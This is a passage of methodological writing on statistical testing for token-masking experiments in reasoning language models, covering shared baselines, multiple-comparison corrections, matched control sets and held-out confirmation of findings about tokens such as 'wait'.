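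The paper plots the changes but doesn't report their median. Jiang and colleagues say that the great majority lie within one point of zero. We estimate that about 90% of useless tokens would fall in that range with an accurate baseline and about 73% with a baseline 1s too high, so their description fits either case.

Statisticians developed a formal version of this check for studies that test thousands of genes at once. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) describes Efron's finding that correlation between tests can change the centre and spread of the useless candidates' results. Conclusions based on the standard normal distribution can then be badly wrong. Efron's remedy is to estimate the centre and spread from the bulk of the data, which gives an empirical null.

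*Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) shows how much this can matter. One example compares the activity of 7,680 genes in four men with HIV and four without. In theory, the standardised results for genes that don't differ between the groups should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the bulk of the results had a mean of about −0.11 and a standard deviation of about 0.75. Replacing the theoretical values with these raised the number of Benjamini-Hochberg findings at q = 0.10 from 22 to 180. In a breast cancer study, the bulk of the results spread more widely than theory predicts, and the same adjustment reduced the findings from 107 to none.

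Under our assumptions, a token screen resembles the HIV example. The changes measured for useless tokens all include the same baseline error, so they differ from one another only because of noise in each token's own runs. They have a standard deviation of s around a common centre, rather than √2 × s around zero. A researcher can therefore subtract the median change from every change and judge the result against s. This tests whether masking a token does more harm than masking a typical candidate.

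The adjustment could help or hurt the case for individual pillars, depending on each benchmark's median change, which is unreported. The p-value of 0.0038 for "certain" puts its Δ about 4.1s below zero. If the median change is zero, "certain" is 4.1 standard errors below the typical candidate and passes the Bonferroni correction, which requires 3.66. If the median is 1s below zero, the gap is only 3.1 standard errors, the p-value is about 0.002, and "certain" fails. The token "-like", at 4.5s below zero on IFEval, would also pass in the first case and fail in the second.

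The method assumes that most results near the centre come from useless candidates, and the calculation for "certain" also assumes that all the masked accuracies are equally noisy. Estimating the null from the data also adds uncertainty. In a simulation in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, it made the standard errors of estimated false discovery rates two to three times as large near the decision threshold.

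### What would make the sign argument work

A more accurate baseline would bring the directions closer to independent coin tosses. The University of Virginia Library cites a rule that the control should have √k times as many observations as each of the k treatments. With 200 tokens, the baseline would need about 14 times as many runs as each ablation. The rule is meant to improve power, and some dependence between the directions would remain. If the more accurate baseline is too high by one of its own standard errors, we calculate about 7.8 false drops and 2.2 false gains. For seven findings on one benchmark and three on the other, the probability that all ten point the same way would be about 0.016. That is eight times the p-value Jiang and colleagues report, but still significant.

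Measuring a separate baseline for every token would make the baseline errors fully independent, but it would take about twice as many runs as the original screen. Pooling all those baseline runs into one shared baseline would be better. It would almost eliminate the dependence between comparisons and reduce the standard error of each one by nearly 30%.

The existing runs can also give a rough estimate of how far off the baseline might be. The simplest method is to divide the standard deviation of the runs' average scores by the square root of the number of runs. Wang warns that this estimate can be quite inaccurate and shows that results for individual questions give a much better one.

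If rerunning the baseline is too expensive, the researcher can keep the shared baseline and replace the coin-toss calculation with a simulation:

1. For each problem, pool the runs from all conditions, masked and unmasked, to estimate the model's chance of solving it.
2. Use these chances to simulate one baseline and 200 masked accuracies, with the same number of runs as in the real screen.
3. Compare all 200 simulated accuracies with that one baseline, using the same test and the same minimum change of 0.01. Count the significant drops and gains.
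4. Do the same for the other benchmark, then repeat the whole procedure thousands of times.
5. Find how often the simulated split is at least as one-sided as the real one, on a measure chosen in advance, such as the total number of drops minus the total number of gains.

In step 3, the researcher must not draw a new baseline for each token, because that would make the simulated directions independent, like coin tosses. *Testing Treatment Effect Heterogeneity with Functional Outcomes* (2026) applies the same principle when testing several treatments against one control group. Its bootstrap gives each observation a random weight and reuses the control group's weights in every comparison, which reproduces the dependence between the real comparisons.

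The simulation accounts for a lucky baseline but not for a general harm from masking, because it assumes that masks do nothing. To account for both, the researcher can mask ordinary tokens of similar frequency and compare them with the same baseline. A lucky baseline or a harm common to all masks of that frequency would lower the results for these control tokens as much as those for the Rock Tokens. If 200 control tokens also gave about seven drops and no gains on MATH-500, the direction of the Rock Token results would be no evidence that those tokens are special. If the controls gave a few drops and about as many gains, the ten-to-nil split would be much harder to dismiss.

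Jiang and colleagues already had a frequency-matched set of tokens, including "triangle", "equation" and "must". They used it to show that Rock Tokens are mostly structural while equally common tokens mostly carry content, but they report masking results only for the Rock Token candidates.

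## Claims about a whole set of tokens and the controls they need

Jiang and colleagues do not say which of their ten pillars are real, only that some of them are. This is a claim about a set of tokens, and researchers make several kinds of claim about sets, each of which needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| At least one token in the set matters | Simes test |
| At least k tokens in the set matter | Closed testing |
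| Each of these named tokens matters | Bonferroni or Holm correction |
| The model needs the set as a whole | One test with every token in the set masked together |

Showing that a particular token matters also shows that at least one token in the set does. The claim that the set matters as a whole is separate from both, because a model may still perform well when any one of several tokens is removed but fail when all of them are.

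### Whether any token matters

The Simes test combines the m p-values of a screen into one. If p(1) to p(m) are the p-values from smallest to largest, then

p_Simes = the smallest value of m × p(k)/k over all ranks k.

If the Simes p-value is 0.05 or less, the researcher rejects the global null hypothesis that no token in the set has an effect. At k = 1 the formula gives the Bonferroni-adjusted smallest p-value, so the Simes p-value is never higher than that and can be much lower when several p-values are fairly small.

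The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure yields at least one finding at rate q when some p(k) is at most kq/m. Multiplying both sides by m/k gives m × p(k)/k ≤ q, which is the condition for the Simes test to reject at level q. The procedure therefore yields a finding exactly when the Simes test rejects. If all m tokens are useless, any finding is false, and the proof in the section on Benjamini-Hochberg shows that the probability of a finding is q when the tests are independent. The Simes test therefore has an error rate of q in that case.

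Jiang and colleagues report no significant results under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q = 0.20 on either benchmark. If their software checked every rank, the Simes p-value is above 0.20 on both. From the smallest p-values, we calculate that it is at most 0.76 on MATH-500 and at most 0.32 on IFEval. Pooling the 400 tests would also give a Simes p-value above 0.20, as it always does when each set's own value is above 0.20.

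Yet the sign test on the same data gave p = 0.00195. The two tests can disagree because the Simes test uses only the sizes of the p-values, while the sign test uses only the directions of the significant effects. If every mask lowered accuracy by half a standard error and the tests of individual tokens were independent, we would expect about 14 significant drops and one significant gain among 200 tokens, for which the sign test gives p = 0.001. The Simes test would reject at the 0.05 level in fewer than 20% of such screens, because hardly any p-values would be very small.

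A sign test can therefore detect a slight general harm that the Simes test misses, but it also gives a false positive when the baseline is unlucky. The Simes test keeps its error rate even when all the comparisons share a baseline, provided the errors are roughly normal and no token has an effect.

### How many tokens matter

Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, showed how to put a lower bound on the number of real effects in a group of tokens without identifying them. Their method, a form of closed testing, applies the Simes test to every subset of the tokens and rejects a subset only if the test rejects that subset and every larger set that contains it. The number of real effects in a group is then at least the group's size minus the size of its largest unrejected subset.

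Suppose "so", "thus" and "hence" each have a p-value of 0.03, and "arms" has one of 0.60. The Simes p-values are:

| Subset | Simes p-value |
|---|---|
| All four tokens | 0.040 |
| "so", "thus" and "hence" | 0.030 |
| Any two of these three, with "arms" | 0.045 |
| Any two of these three, without "arms" | 0.030 |
| Any one of these three, with "arms" | 0.060 |

For every pair of connectives, the researcher can reject the hypothesis that both are useless. She cannot reject "so" alone, because "so" and "arms" together give a p-value of 0.06, and she cannot reject "thus" or "hence" alone for the same reason. The largest subset of the three connectives that she cannot reject has one member, so at least two of them matter, but she can't say which.

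This works because the Simes test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the set of all tokens that truly have no effect. When it does not reject this set, the researcher cannot reject any subset of it either. Within any group, the tokens with no effect form such a subset, so her count of real effects is not too high. This holds for every group at once, so she can choose the group after seeing the results.

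Closed testing gives a much stricter guarantee than false discovery rate control. In the section on Benjamini-Hochberg, five of the ten invented p-values counted as findings at q = 0.05. Closed testing at the same level shows only that at least one of those five is real.

For the Rock Tokens, closed testing gives a lower bound of zero for every group, including the seven pillars on MATH-500, because every group is part of the full set of 200 tokens and the Simes test does not reject that set at 0.20.

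### Masking the whole set at once

A researcher can test whether a model needs a set of words by masking all of them in the same run and comparing accuracy with and without the mask. This is one comparison, so it needs no correction for the number of words if she chose the set in advance. If she tests five sets, she needs to correct for five comparisons.

Joint masking can detect effects that are too small to find singly. Suppose masking any one of eight words lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, and masking all eight lowers it by four points. With 500 problems, 10% of them discordant, a single test has about an 80% chance of detecting the joint effect. We calculate that a researcher who tests the eight words separately with Bonferroni correction has only about a 1% chance of detecting each one.

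The effects of masking individual tokens often don't add up to the effect of masking them together. If "So" and "Thus" can replace each other, masking either one alone may not change accuracy, while masking both may lower it by three points. The combined effect can also be smaller than the sum. If two masks each make the model fail the same ten problems out of 500, each lowers accuracy by two points alone, and together they still lower it by two.

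In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) measured how far joint and single ablation effects can differ, although in an image classifier rather than a language model. They ablated two types of processing block, Mamba and attention. Replacing the output of all six attention blocks with its average lowered accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, about seven times the sum of the six single effects. Doing the same to the six Mamba blocks lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, or 3.7 times the sum of their single effects. In two larger models, the ratios ranged from 4.0 to 8.4.

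Any large disturbance would produce part of this excess, so Kousar and Zia also added disturbances of the same size with their components shuffled, while preserving how the disturbances to different blocks lined up. Their combined effect was only 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of their single effects. Most of the excess thus came from what the blocks computed, which single ablations had badly understated.

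*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for cases like this, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. It notes that an ablation can then leave the behaviour unchanged because the remaining pathways compensate.

To measure how two tokens a and b depend on each other, a researcher can calculate their interaction:

I(a, b) = Δ(a and b masked) − Δ(a masked) − Δ(b masked).

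A negative interaction means that masking both tokens does more harm than the single effects predict. It is hard to measure because it combines four accuracies, while a single Δ combines two, so its variance is twice as large if the runs are independent. Kousar and Zia tested all 66 pairs of 12 blocks and found nine significant interactions after Holm correction, all negative and all between blocks of the same type. With 200 tokens there are 19,900 pairs, and the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0000025, so testing a few pairs of obvious substitutes makes more sense.

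### Three studies of "wait"

Three studies from 2025 masked sets of words such as "wait" and reached different conclusions. Wang and colleagues concluded that explicit reflection is not essential for advanced reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* found such words largely dispensable, and *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* found them critical.

| Study | Words | Models | Mathematics benchmarks | Token limit |
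|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Hesitation (ah, hmm, maybe, oh, wait), contrast (but, however), alternatives (alternative, alternatively, another, any, other), checking (again, check, double-check, verify) and "now" | QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Qwen3 (four sizes) | AMC 2023, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 | 32,768 |
| *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* | wait, hmm, hold on, alternatively, maybe, however, but, okay | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500, OlympiadBench, Minerva, AMC, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 | 8,192 |
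| *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* | Probably openings (first, I, let, now, okay, so, to), logical links (if, since, then, therefore) and doubt or contrast (but, hmm, maybe, wait) | Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, QwQ-32B | GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024 | Not stated for this test |

Wang and colleagues drew up the word list for their method, NoWait, from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, which they also used as a test set. They describe the list as the 15 most frequent words, but it has 17. Like QwQ-32B, the models Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-32B had mixed results. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 6.00 points on AMC 2023, lost 0.67 on AIME 2024 and gained 3.34 on AIME 2025. Qwen3-32B lost 0.83, gained 2.00 and lost 2.23 on the same tests, based on the printed accuracies, although the paper prints the last change as −2.67. The answers of all three models became 13% to 31%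 shorter.

The smaller Qwen3 models, which learned from a larger model's output, lost more than five points of accuracy on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025 under the mask.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* applies a penalty to the words' scores so large that the model never chooses them, so it amounts to a mask. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | No mask | Masked | Change |
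|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.2 | 77.7 | −1.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.0 | 43.8 | +0.8 |
| Minerva | 29.3 | 27.7 | −1.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.8 | 20.1 | −1.7 |
| AMC | 55.4 | 57.2 | +1.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.4 | 18.8 | −1.6 |

The paper reports that the average rose from 43.9 to 44.0. We could not reproduce this from the six scores, which average 41.5 without the mask and 40.9 with it. Accuracy fell on four of the six benchmarks.

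*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* selected tokens differently, by estimating at each step of a solution how much information the model's internal state carried about the correct answer. The estimate jumped at a few steps, and the tokens most often associated with the jumps included "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Masking more of these tokens tended to lower accuracy further, but the paper shows the size of the drop only in a graph. The list in the table above comes from another experiment in the same paper, so the masked set may have been somewhat different.

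### Noise, token limits and word lists

Noise explains much of the apparent conflict between the first two studies. In Wang and colleagues, the average change across the nine mathematics results for the three larger models is +1.2 points, with an estimated standard error of about 1.4. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, the average change is −0.6 points, with an estimated standard error of about 1.0. We estimated both standard errors using Sida Wang's rule, assuming that question noise is 20% of single-answer variance. Each average is consistent with no effect, with the other study's average, and with a loss of a point or more.

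In Wang and colleagues' image and video tests, accuracy fell with masking in nine of ten tests across two models. These results are less reassuring than their claim that masking does not compromise the models' usefulness. The largest loss was 7.25 points, and the only gain was 0.06 points. A sign test gives p = 0.021, but the signs are not fully independent because two of the benchmarks, MMMU and MMMU-Pro, share questions.

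A token limit can hide the harm done by a mask that shortens responses, because a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. The unmasked model in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* wrote an average of 7,410 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, with a limit of 8,192, so it must often have reached the limit. With the mask, the average fell to 5,694. The paper reports that the share of failures due to truncation or excessive reflection fell from 86% to 37%.

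Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, for an accuracy of 42%. With the mask it finishes 80% and gets 52.5% of those right, which is also 42%. Its reasoning may have become considerably worse, but using fewer tokens let it finish enough extra answers to make up the difference. A model tends to finish the easier problems, so comparing only the finished answers is unfair. The researcher should raise the limit until nearly every answer finishes under both conditions. Wang and colleagues' limit of 32,768 tokens comes closer to this, since QwQ-32B averaged about 15,000 tokens on AIME 2025.

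The word lists probably explain most of the disagreement with *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. Only five of its 15 words ("hmm", "wait", "but", "now" and "maybe") are on the NoWait list. Most of the others, such as "so", "let", "if", "then" and "therefore", introduce a step in an argument instead of questioning one. A model that cannot write "let", "if" or "therefore" has lost much of the ordinary language of mathematics, so a large drop would be weak evidence about "wait".

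Even the NoWait list covers more than its listed words, because it includes tokens that merely contain one. "Know" contains "now", "many" contains "any", and "distribution" contains "but". The breadth of the mask depends on how many of these accidental matches Wang and colleagues removed by hand.

Differences between models must matter too, since the same NoWait list hurt the smaller Qwen3 models on AIME 2025 far more than it hurt Qwen3-32B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distillation. But the model in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* is also distilled, and it lost only 1.6 points on the same benchmark. Its tighter token limit may have concealed a larger loss.

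None of the three studies reports masking "wait" alone and comparing the result with suitable controls. Their results are equally compatible with a model that depends on "so" and "if" but hardly on "wait", and with a model that needs some way of expressing doubt, regardless of which word it uses.

### What a drop in accuracy means

A masking experiment compares the same problems with and without a word, so their difficulty cannot explain the difference. Difficulty can, however, explain a correlation between a word and wrong answers. *Oops, Wait* measured how likely a 32-billion-parameter model was to begin a new paragraph with "wait". The average probability was 15.40% in solutions that ended correctly and 25.75% in those that did not, but hard problems could have caused both the hesitation and the mistakes.

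However, the experiment measures the effect of banning a token, which is not the same as the effect of the reasoning that the token usually introduces. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* observed that when a model cannot write "Wait", it may write "But wait" instead. The paper suggests that this is why accuracy sometimes rose as more tokens were masked. It also takes these fluctuations as further support for the importance of thinking tokens, which seems unjustified because we would expect noise to produce an uneven curve on a benchmark as small as AIME 2024.

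Because of such substitutes, a token may have an effect when the model uses it even if masking it changes nothing. If the claim is about a word, the researcher should mask all its spellings together.

A mask also blocks every use of a word, even if some help and others harm. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) examined four occurrences of "Wait" in one solution in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*. They judged two early ones productive, the first because it uncovered a misreading of the problem. They judged two later ones wasteful, including one where the model questioned a step it had already confirmed, which added about 700 tokens. This is a single example, but it shows how a mask's helpful and harmful effects could cancel out.

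Masking can also do harm by forcing the model to write something unusual. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* found that, in the 100 responses with the most occurrences of "wait", the model gave the word an average probability of 0.88 where it appeared. Masking a token with that probability multiplies the probability of every other token by 1/0.12, or about eight. A continuation that had a 1% chance now has about an 8% chance, and if the model picks it, the rest of the response builds on it.

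Kousar and Zia found a similar problem with single blocks of their image classifier. In the smallest model, the damage from removing a block's output differed on average by less than 0.05 percentage points from the damage caused by a shuffled disturbance of the same size. Single ablations in that model therefore mostly measured how sensitive the network was at that block, not what the block had computed. The same test showed clear differences of up to 4.2 points in two other classifiers, so it can detect when a block's content matters.

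### Matched control sets

To show that a set of tokens is special, a researcher needs to compare the effect of masking it with the effect of masking similar sets. Tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary are poor controls, because most are too rare for masking them to matter. The controls should match the candidates in number and in how often the model produces them in its normal answers.

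Frequency is a natural choice for matching control tokens because the expected number of times a token appears in an answer equals the sum of its probabilities over all the steps. Removing tokens with the same frequency therefore forces the model to choose a different token about equally often, at least until the first change. The tokens can still differ in how hard they are to replace, since one may have a probability of 0.9 at a few steps and another a probability of 0.05 at many. The researcher can also match tokens on their average probability at the places where they appear.

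For a set of eight candidates, the procedure is:

1. For each candidate, list other tokens with a similar frequency and average probability, leaving out all the candidates and their other spellings.
2. Draw one token from each list, without repeats, to form a control set of eight.
3. Mask the control set on the same problems, with as many answers per problem as for the candidates, and record the accuracy change.
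4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B control sets.
5. Count the control sets that lower accuracy at least as much as the candidates do. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

This is a Monte Carlo p-value, with the same add-one rule as for permutations. It tests whether the candidates matter more than similar tokens, not whether they matter at all. An error in the shared baseline shifts the candidates and the controls equally, so the ranking does not change. With fewer than 19 control sets, the p-value cannot reach 0.05. Yu and colleagues' single list of random words could not provide such a test.

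The most common words may not have well-matched control tokens. The model in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* wrote an average of 106 thinking tokens per response, and about 37% of them, or roughly 40 per response, were "wait". Few other tokens are as common, and many of those are digits, mathematical symbols or words like "the". Masking them would severely impair the model, so masking "wait" would look harmless by comparison. In that case, it is better to report the effect against the unmasked baseline and say that no fair control was available.

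### Five attention heads and a thousand controls

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows how much matched controls can establish. The study removed attention heads from GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads in 12 layers. Each test sequence contained four unrelated words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to write the fourth. Huang generated 200 sequences, used half to find the five heads whose removal hurt performance most, and measured the effect of removing them again on the other half.

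The measure was the natural log probability of the correct word, in nats. GPT-2 small already solved 99.5% of the sequences, so accuracy might not have shown a loss of confidence that left the chosen word unchanged. On the second half of the data, removing one of the five heads lowered the log probability by an average of 0.412 nats, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 0.66.

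Huang compared this with the effects of 1,000 random groups of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats. Another 1,000 groups, which averaged 0.051 nats, had the same number of heads in each layer as the candidates but included none of them. This second control was important because four of the five candidates were in the first two layers, where any head might have mattered more. No group in either control had an effect as large as the candidates', so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001, for both.

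Huang then tested whether the five heads mattered specifically for copying. He subtracted their effect on simple addition problems from their effect on copying, and did the same for random groups of heads. The difference was 0.139 nats for the five heads and averaged 0.011 for the random groups (p = 0.078). A larger run with 500 examples, which Huang had committed to in advance, gave a difference of 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). Huang concluded that the heads have a reproducible effect on copying, but that the evidence does not show the effect is specific to that task.

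Addition was a weak comparison because the model got none of the addition problems right. Log probability can still fall when accuracy is already zero, but it is unclear what a small change means for a task the model cannot do. A token study should use a control task on which accuracy can either rise or fall.

Huang never removed the five heads together. Each group's effect is the average of its single-head effects, so the 1,000 controls needed no extra computation. The result supports a claim about the average importance of these heads, but not about what the model would lose without all five. A researcher who screens 200 tokens one at a time can use the same shortcut, with the same limitation. Control sets for joint masking need new runs, so 1,000 of them would take a lot of computation.

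The study also found that an earlier piece of ablation code, meant to remove heads, instead erased part of the signal after the model had mixed the heads' outputs. The effects it measured had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two methods' top five heads had none in common. A token mask is easier to check, because the researcher can search the masked model's answers for the token, which should never appear.

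### A network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a control that replaces the whole model. The researcher keeps the architecture, resets the weights to random values and repeats the entire analysis. If the random networks often produce results as strong as the trained network's, the analysis has not found anything that the model learned. The p-value again comes from the add-one formula, with each random network counted as one draw.

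The paper tested this on BERT with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, a simple classifier was trained to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones using the network's internal activity. Every layer of the trained network did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 randomly reset networks. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers did. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not have revealed this, because the accuracies really were far above chance, but chance was the wrong baseline.

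The researcher needs a control in which the model works normally and the masks are known to do nothing. A random network is no use for masking on MATH-500, because it would solve no problems with or without the mask. She could run a sham screen by masking 200 tokens that never appear in the model's normal answers, such as words in an unrelated script, and comparing every result with the original baseline. Any pillars she finds this way are false. If the sham screen also produced about seven drops and no gains, the baseline or the test would be at fault. A sham screen cannot detect the slight harm that comes from masking any common word, so it does not replace controls matched for frequency.

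## Exploratory candidates and confirmed findings

When a token stands out in a screen, even against matched controls, the researcher has still picked it because of its results, so it is an exploratory candidate. It becomes a confirmed finding if it passes a test that she fixed in advance, using data that played no part in picking it and correcting for all the tokens she retests.

Whether a finding is exploratory or confirmed depends on how the researcher used the data, not on the p-value. Suppose "therefore" has a p-value of 0.0001 in a screen of 200 tokens, or 0.02 after Bonferroni correction, and "thus" has a p-value of 0.03 in a planned test of that token alone on new problems. The corrected p-value for "therefore" is about as convincing as the p-value for "thus", but only "thus" is a confirmed finding. Bonferroni correction accounts for the 200 tests, but not for any changes she made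 to the token limit or runs she discarded after seeing the results. The measured effect of "therefore" is probably also too large, because she selected the token for its large effect.

### New answers to old problems

The easiest retest is to sample new answers to the same 500 problems. This proves little, because the token was chosen partly from results on those problems. New answers give a fresh draw of the prediction noise in the measured drop, but the question noise, which comes from the benchmark's particular selection of problems, stays the same.

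In an extreme example from Wang, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test gives the same two-question lead every time, but on another 100 questions each score would typically shift by about five, so the lead could easily reverse. Wang makes the same objection to training curves. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so a model that scores higher at every checkpoint has not replicated its lead many times, even though it looks that way.

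We estimated how much reusing the same problems matters in a screen of 200 tokens on 500 problems, with five answers per problem. We assumed that each mask helps on some problems and harms on others, with no average effect on problems of this kind. We also assumed independent tests and question noise equal to 20% of single-answer variance. The largest measured drop is then about 3.2 points. About 1.8 of these points come from the choice of problems and will remain however many new answers the researcher samples. If she retests that token on the same problems with five new answers each, she has about a 30% chance of another significant drop. On 500 new problems, the chance is 2.5%.

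Question noise is probably lower than 20% for many masks. New answers can also support the narrower claim that the mask lowers accuracy on these 500 problems. Wang considers this claim sufficient only when the questions themselves are the goal, as in a driving test with published questions. The researcher must also sample new answers for the baseline, or the baseline's error will carry over into the retest.

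### New problems, benchmarks and models

To confirm a claim about a kind of problem, the researcher needs new problems of that kind. For MATH-500, she could use the other 4,500 test problems in MATH, as long as the model did not train on them.

Replicating the effect on a new benchmark would support the broader claim that it extends to another kind of task. A failure to replicate it there would not refute the original claim, because a token can matter for mathematics and not for following instructions, so she should test new problems of the original kind first. Replicating the effect in a new model would support the claim that it does not depend on one model's training. She should also test that model on new problems, because similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, and a chance result on the original 500 could recur.

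Splitting a dataset does not always produce independent samples. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, used a fixed rule to divide submissions into a discovery set and a confirmation set. But the same author could appear in both sets, and the researchers had developed their code with access to all the submissions. The paper therefore describes the split as an internal replication device rather than a held-out sample. Splitting a benchmark that contains near-duplicate problems has the same weakness unless the researcher keeps all versions of a problem in the same set.

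The same study registered a plan for 27 results when one of them was already known. It labels this analysis "pre-specified-but-post-hoc" because shared data are not held-out data, even when a plan fixes how they are analyzed.

### Two studies with held-out data

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) studied how a language model brings something it has inferred, such as the language of a passage, into a form it can report. Each prompt matched four languages to letters in a table, and the model had to give the letter for the passage's language. Mazaheri replaced the activity at one layer with activity from a prompt in another language. The main measure was how often the model switched to that language's letter, minus how often it gave the other wrong letters.

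Mazaheri chose layer 39 and one of its attention heads by screening many components on 25 items, then kept those choices for all later experiments. Some of these experiments used 80 items, 55 of which were not used in the screening. The effect at layer 39 was 0.400 on the 25 selection items and 0.364 on the 55 held-out items, with a 95% interval of 0.236 to 0.491. One secondary result was no longer significant on the held-out items. Mazaheri could not check the head screen this way because it used only the selection items.

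Mazaheri also notes that the split does not validate the choice of layer 39, since a different screen might have picked another layer. Similarly, confirming that "certain" matters would not show that the screen had found the most important tokens.

In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of whether language models fill gaps in a text from memory, 29 of 30 predictions passed on held-out data after Holm correction. The remaining predicted effect was 0.216 in the full sample and 0.152 in the held-out data. Its uncorrected interval, 0.045 to 0.262, was above zero, but its adjusted p-value was 0.140. The paper accurately calls the effect "unconfirmed on the holdout", since it may well be real and the result does not refute it.

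### A screen followed by a retest

In a two-stage design, the researcher plans for confirmation from the start. She first masks each of 200 tokens on 500 problems, with one answer per problem, which takes 100,000 masked answers. She then shortlists the ten tokens with the largest drops. If she generates another 100,000 answers in the second stage, she can test each of the ten with 10,000 answers to new problems.

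The threshold in the second stage is 0.05/10 = 0.005, not 0.00025. The new data are independent of the screen, so a useless token has the same 0.5% chance of passing no matter how she chose it. By the union bound, the chance that at least one useless token on the shortlist passes is at most 5%. This holds only if she leaves the first-stage results out of the final test.

If 10% of problems are discordant, the standard error falls from 1.41 points in the screen to 0.32 in the retest. The retest can detect an effect of 1.2 points with 80% power, compared with 6.4 points for the screen alone after Bonferroni correction. But a token must first make the shortlist of the ten largest drops. With few real effects among the 200 tokens, the cutoff is about 1.64 standard errors, so a token needs a true effect of about 3.5 points for an 80% chance of making the list.

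The first stage is therefore the bottleneck, and a longer shortlist can help. We calculated the chance of confirming a true two-point effect when the second stage always uses 100,000 masked answers:

| Tokens retested | Answers per token | Threshold | Chance of making the shortlist | Power of the retest | Chance of confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 41% | over 99% | 41% |
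| 20 | 5,000 | 0.0025 | 55% | 93% | 51% |
| 40 | 2,500 | 0.00125 | 72% | 47% | 34% |

A single screen with all 200,000 answers, or 1,000 problems per token, would detect the same effect only about 5% of the time.

Ten thousand new problems may be hard to find. If question noise is 20% of single-answer variance, we estimate that using two answers to each of the 4,500 unused MATH problems gives a minimum detectable effect of 1.3 points for ten tokens, which is nearly as good as using 10,000 separate problems.

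### Pooling both stages

The researcher could instead combine the data from both stages and correct for all 200 tokens. Geneticists face the same choice when they test many genetic markers on some of their samples and then test only the best ones on the rest. Skol and colleagues (2006), in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis*, found that a joint analysis almost always has more power than treating the second stage as a separate replication, even though the joint analysis uses a stricter threshold. They recommend joint analysis especially when the first stage contains at least 30% of the samples.

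*Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) explains that the joint method's gain comes from using the strength of each first-stage result, whereas a separate replication uses only the fact that the result passed the first cutoff. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* applied the joint method to 3,205 genes with a Bonferroni correction for the original number of genes. This approximately preserves the overall error rate for that study's design, which has equal samples in the two stages.

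In the token example, only 500 of the 10,500 answers for each shortlisted token come from the first stage. Pooling the two stages with full correction would raise the minimum detectable effect in the final test from 1.2 to 1.4 points. A more exact threshold would remove most of this disadvantage, because a false finding must also make the shortlist. If the second stage had only 500 problems per token, pooling with full correction would lower the minimum from 5.2 to 4.5 points. We calculate that it becomes better when more than about a third of the data comes from the first stage, which is close to the 30% in Skol and colleagues' recommendation.

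Even when pooling has more power, it does not produce a confirmed finding in the sense used here, because the final test includes the data used to choose the token. Selection also still inflates the pooled effect somewhat, so a researcher who pools should report the second-stage estimate separately.

### What to fix before the retest

New data lose much of their value if the researcher can still choose how to analyse them. If she can report the best of four independent tests, each at the 0.05 level, the chance of a false finding is 18.5%. Before sampling any new answers, she should write down:

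- the tokens, with every spelling that she will mask
- the expected direction, and whether the test is one-sided
- the metric, such as accuracy on one attempt, and how she will score unfinished answers
- the benchmark, and which of its problems she will use
- the number of answers per problem, the sampling settings and the random seed
- the test, the correction and the smallest effect that would matter
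- the stopping rule.

The choice of random seed can change which components are significant. In one experiment, Mazaheri paired prompts at random in four different ways and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to 42 components each time. The four runs gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components, and only 14 were significant in all four. Someone who tried four seeds and reported the longest list would have included nine unstable findings.

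Researchers can register the plan by depositing a dated copy before the experiment, which lets readers check that the plan came first. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of how analytic choices affect explanations of a model's internal workings, registered its plan with two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. The paper also reports that four alternatives to one of its planned choices would have given a higher headline figure, so that choice was not the most flattering one available.

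A plan may change as long as the change does not depend on the results. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for information inside a language model about paths it had not chosen. In one experiment, predictions based on the model's activity had to be correct for both members of a pair. Sion originally planned to count a success rate above 25% as better than chance, because two independent coin-toss guesses are both right 25% of the time. Simulations showed that predictions without real information could both be right up to 50% of the time, because errors within a pair can be related. Sion replaced the test before collecting the data.

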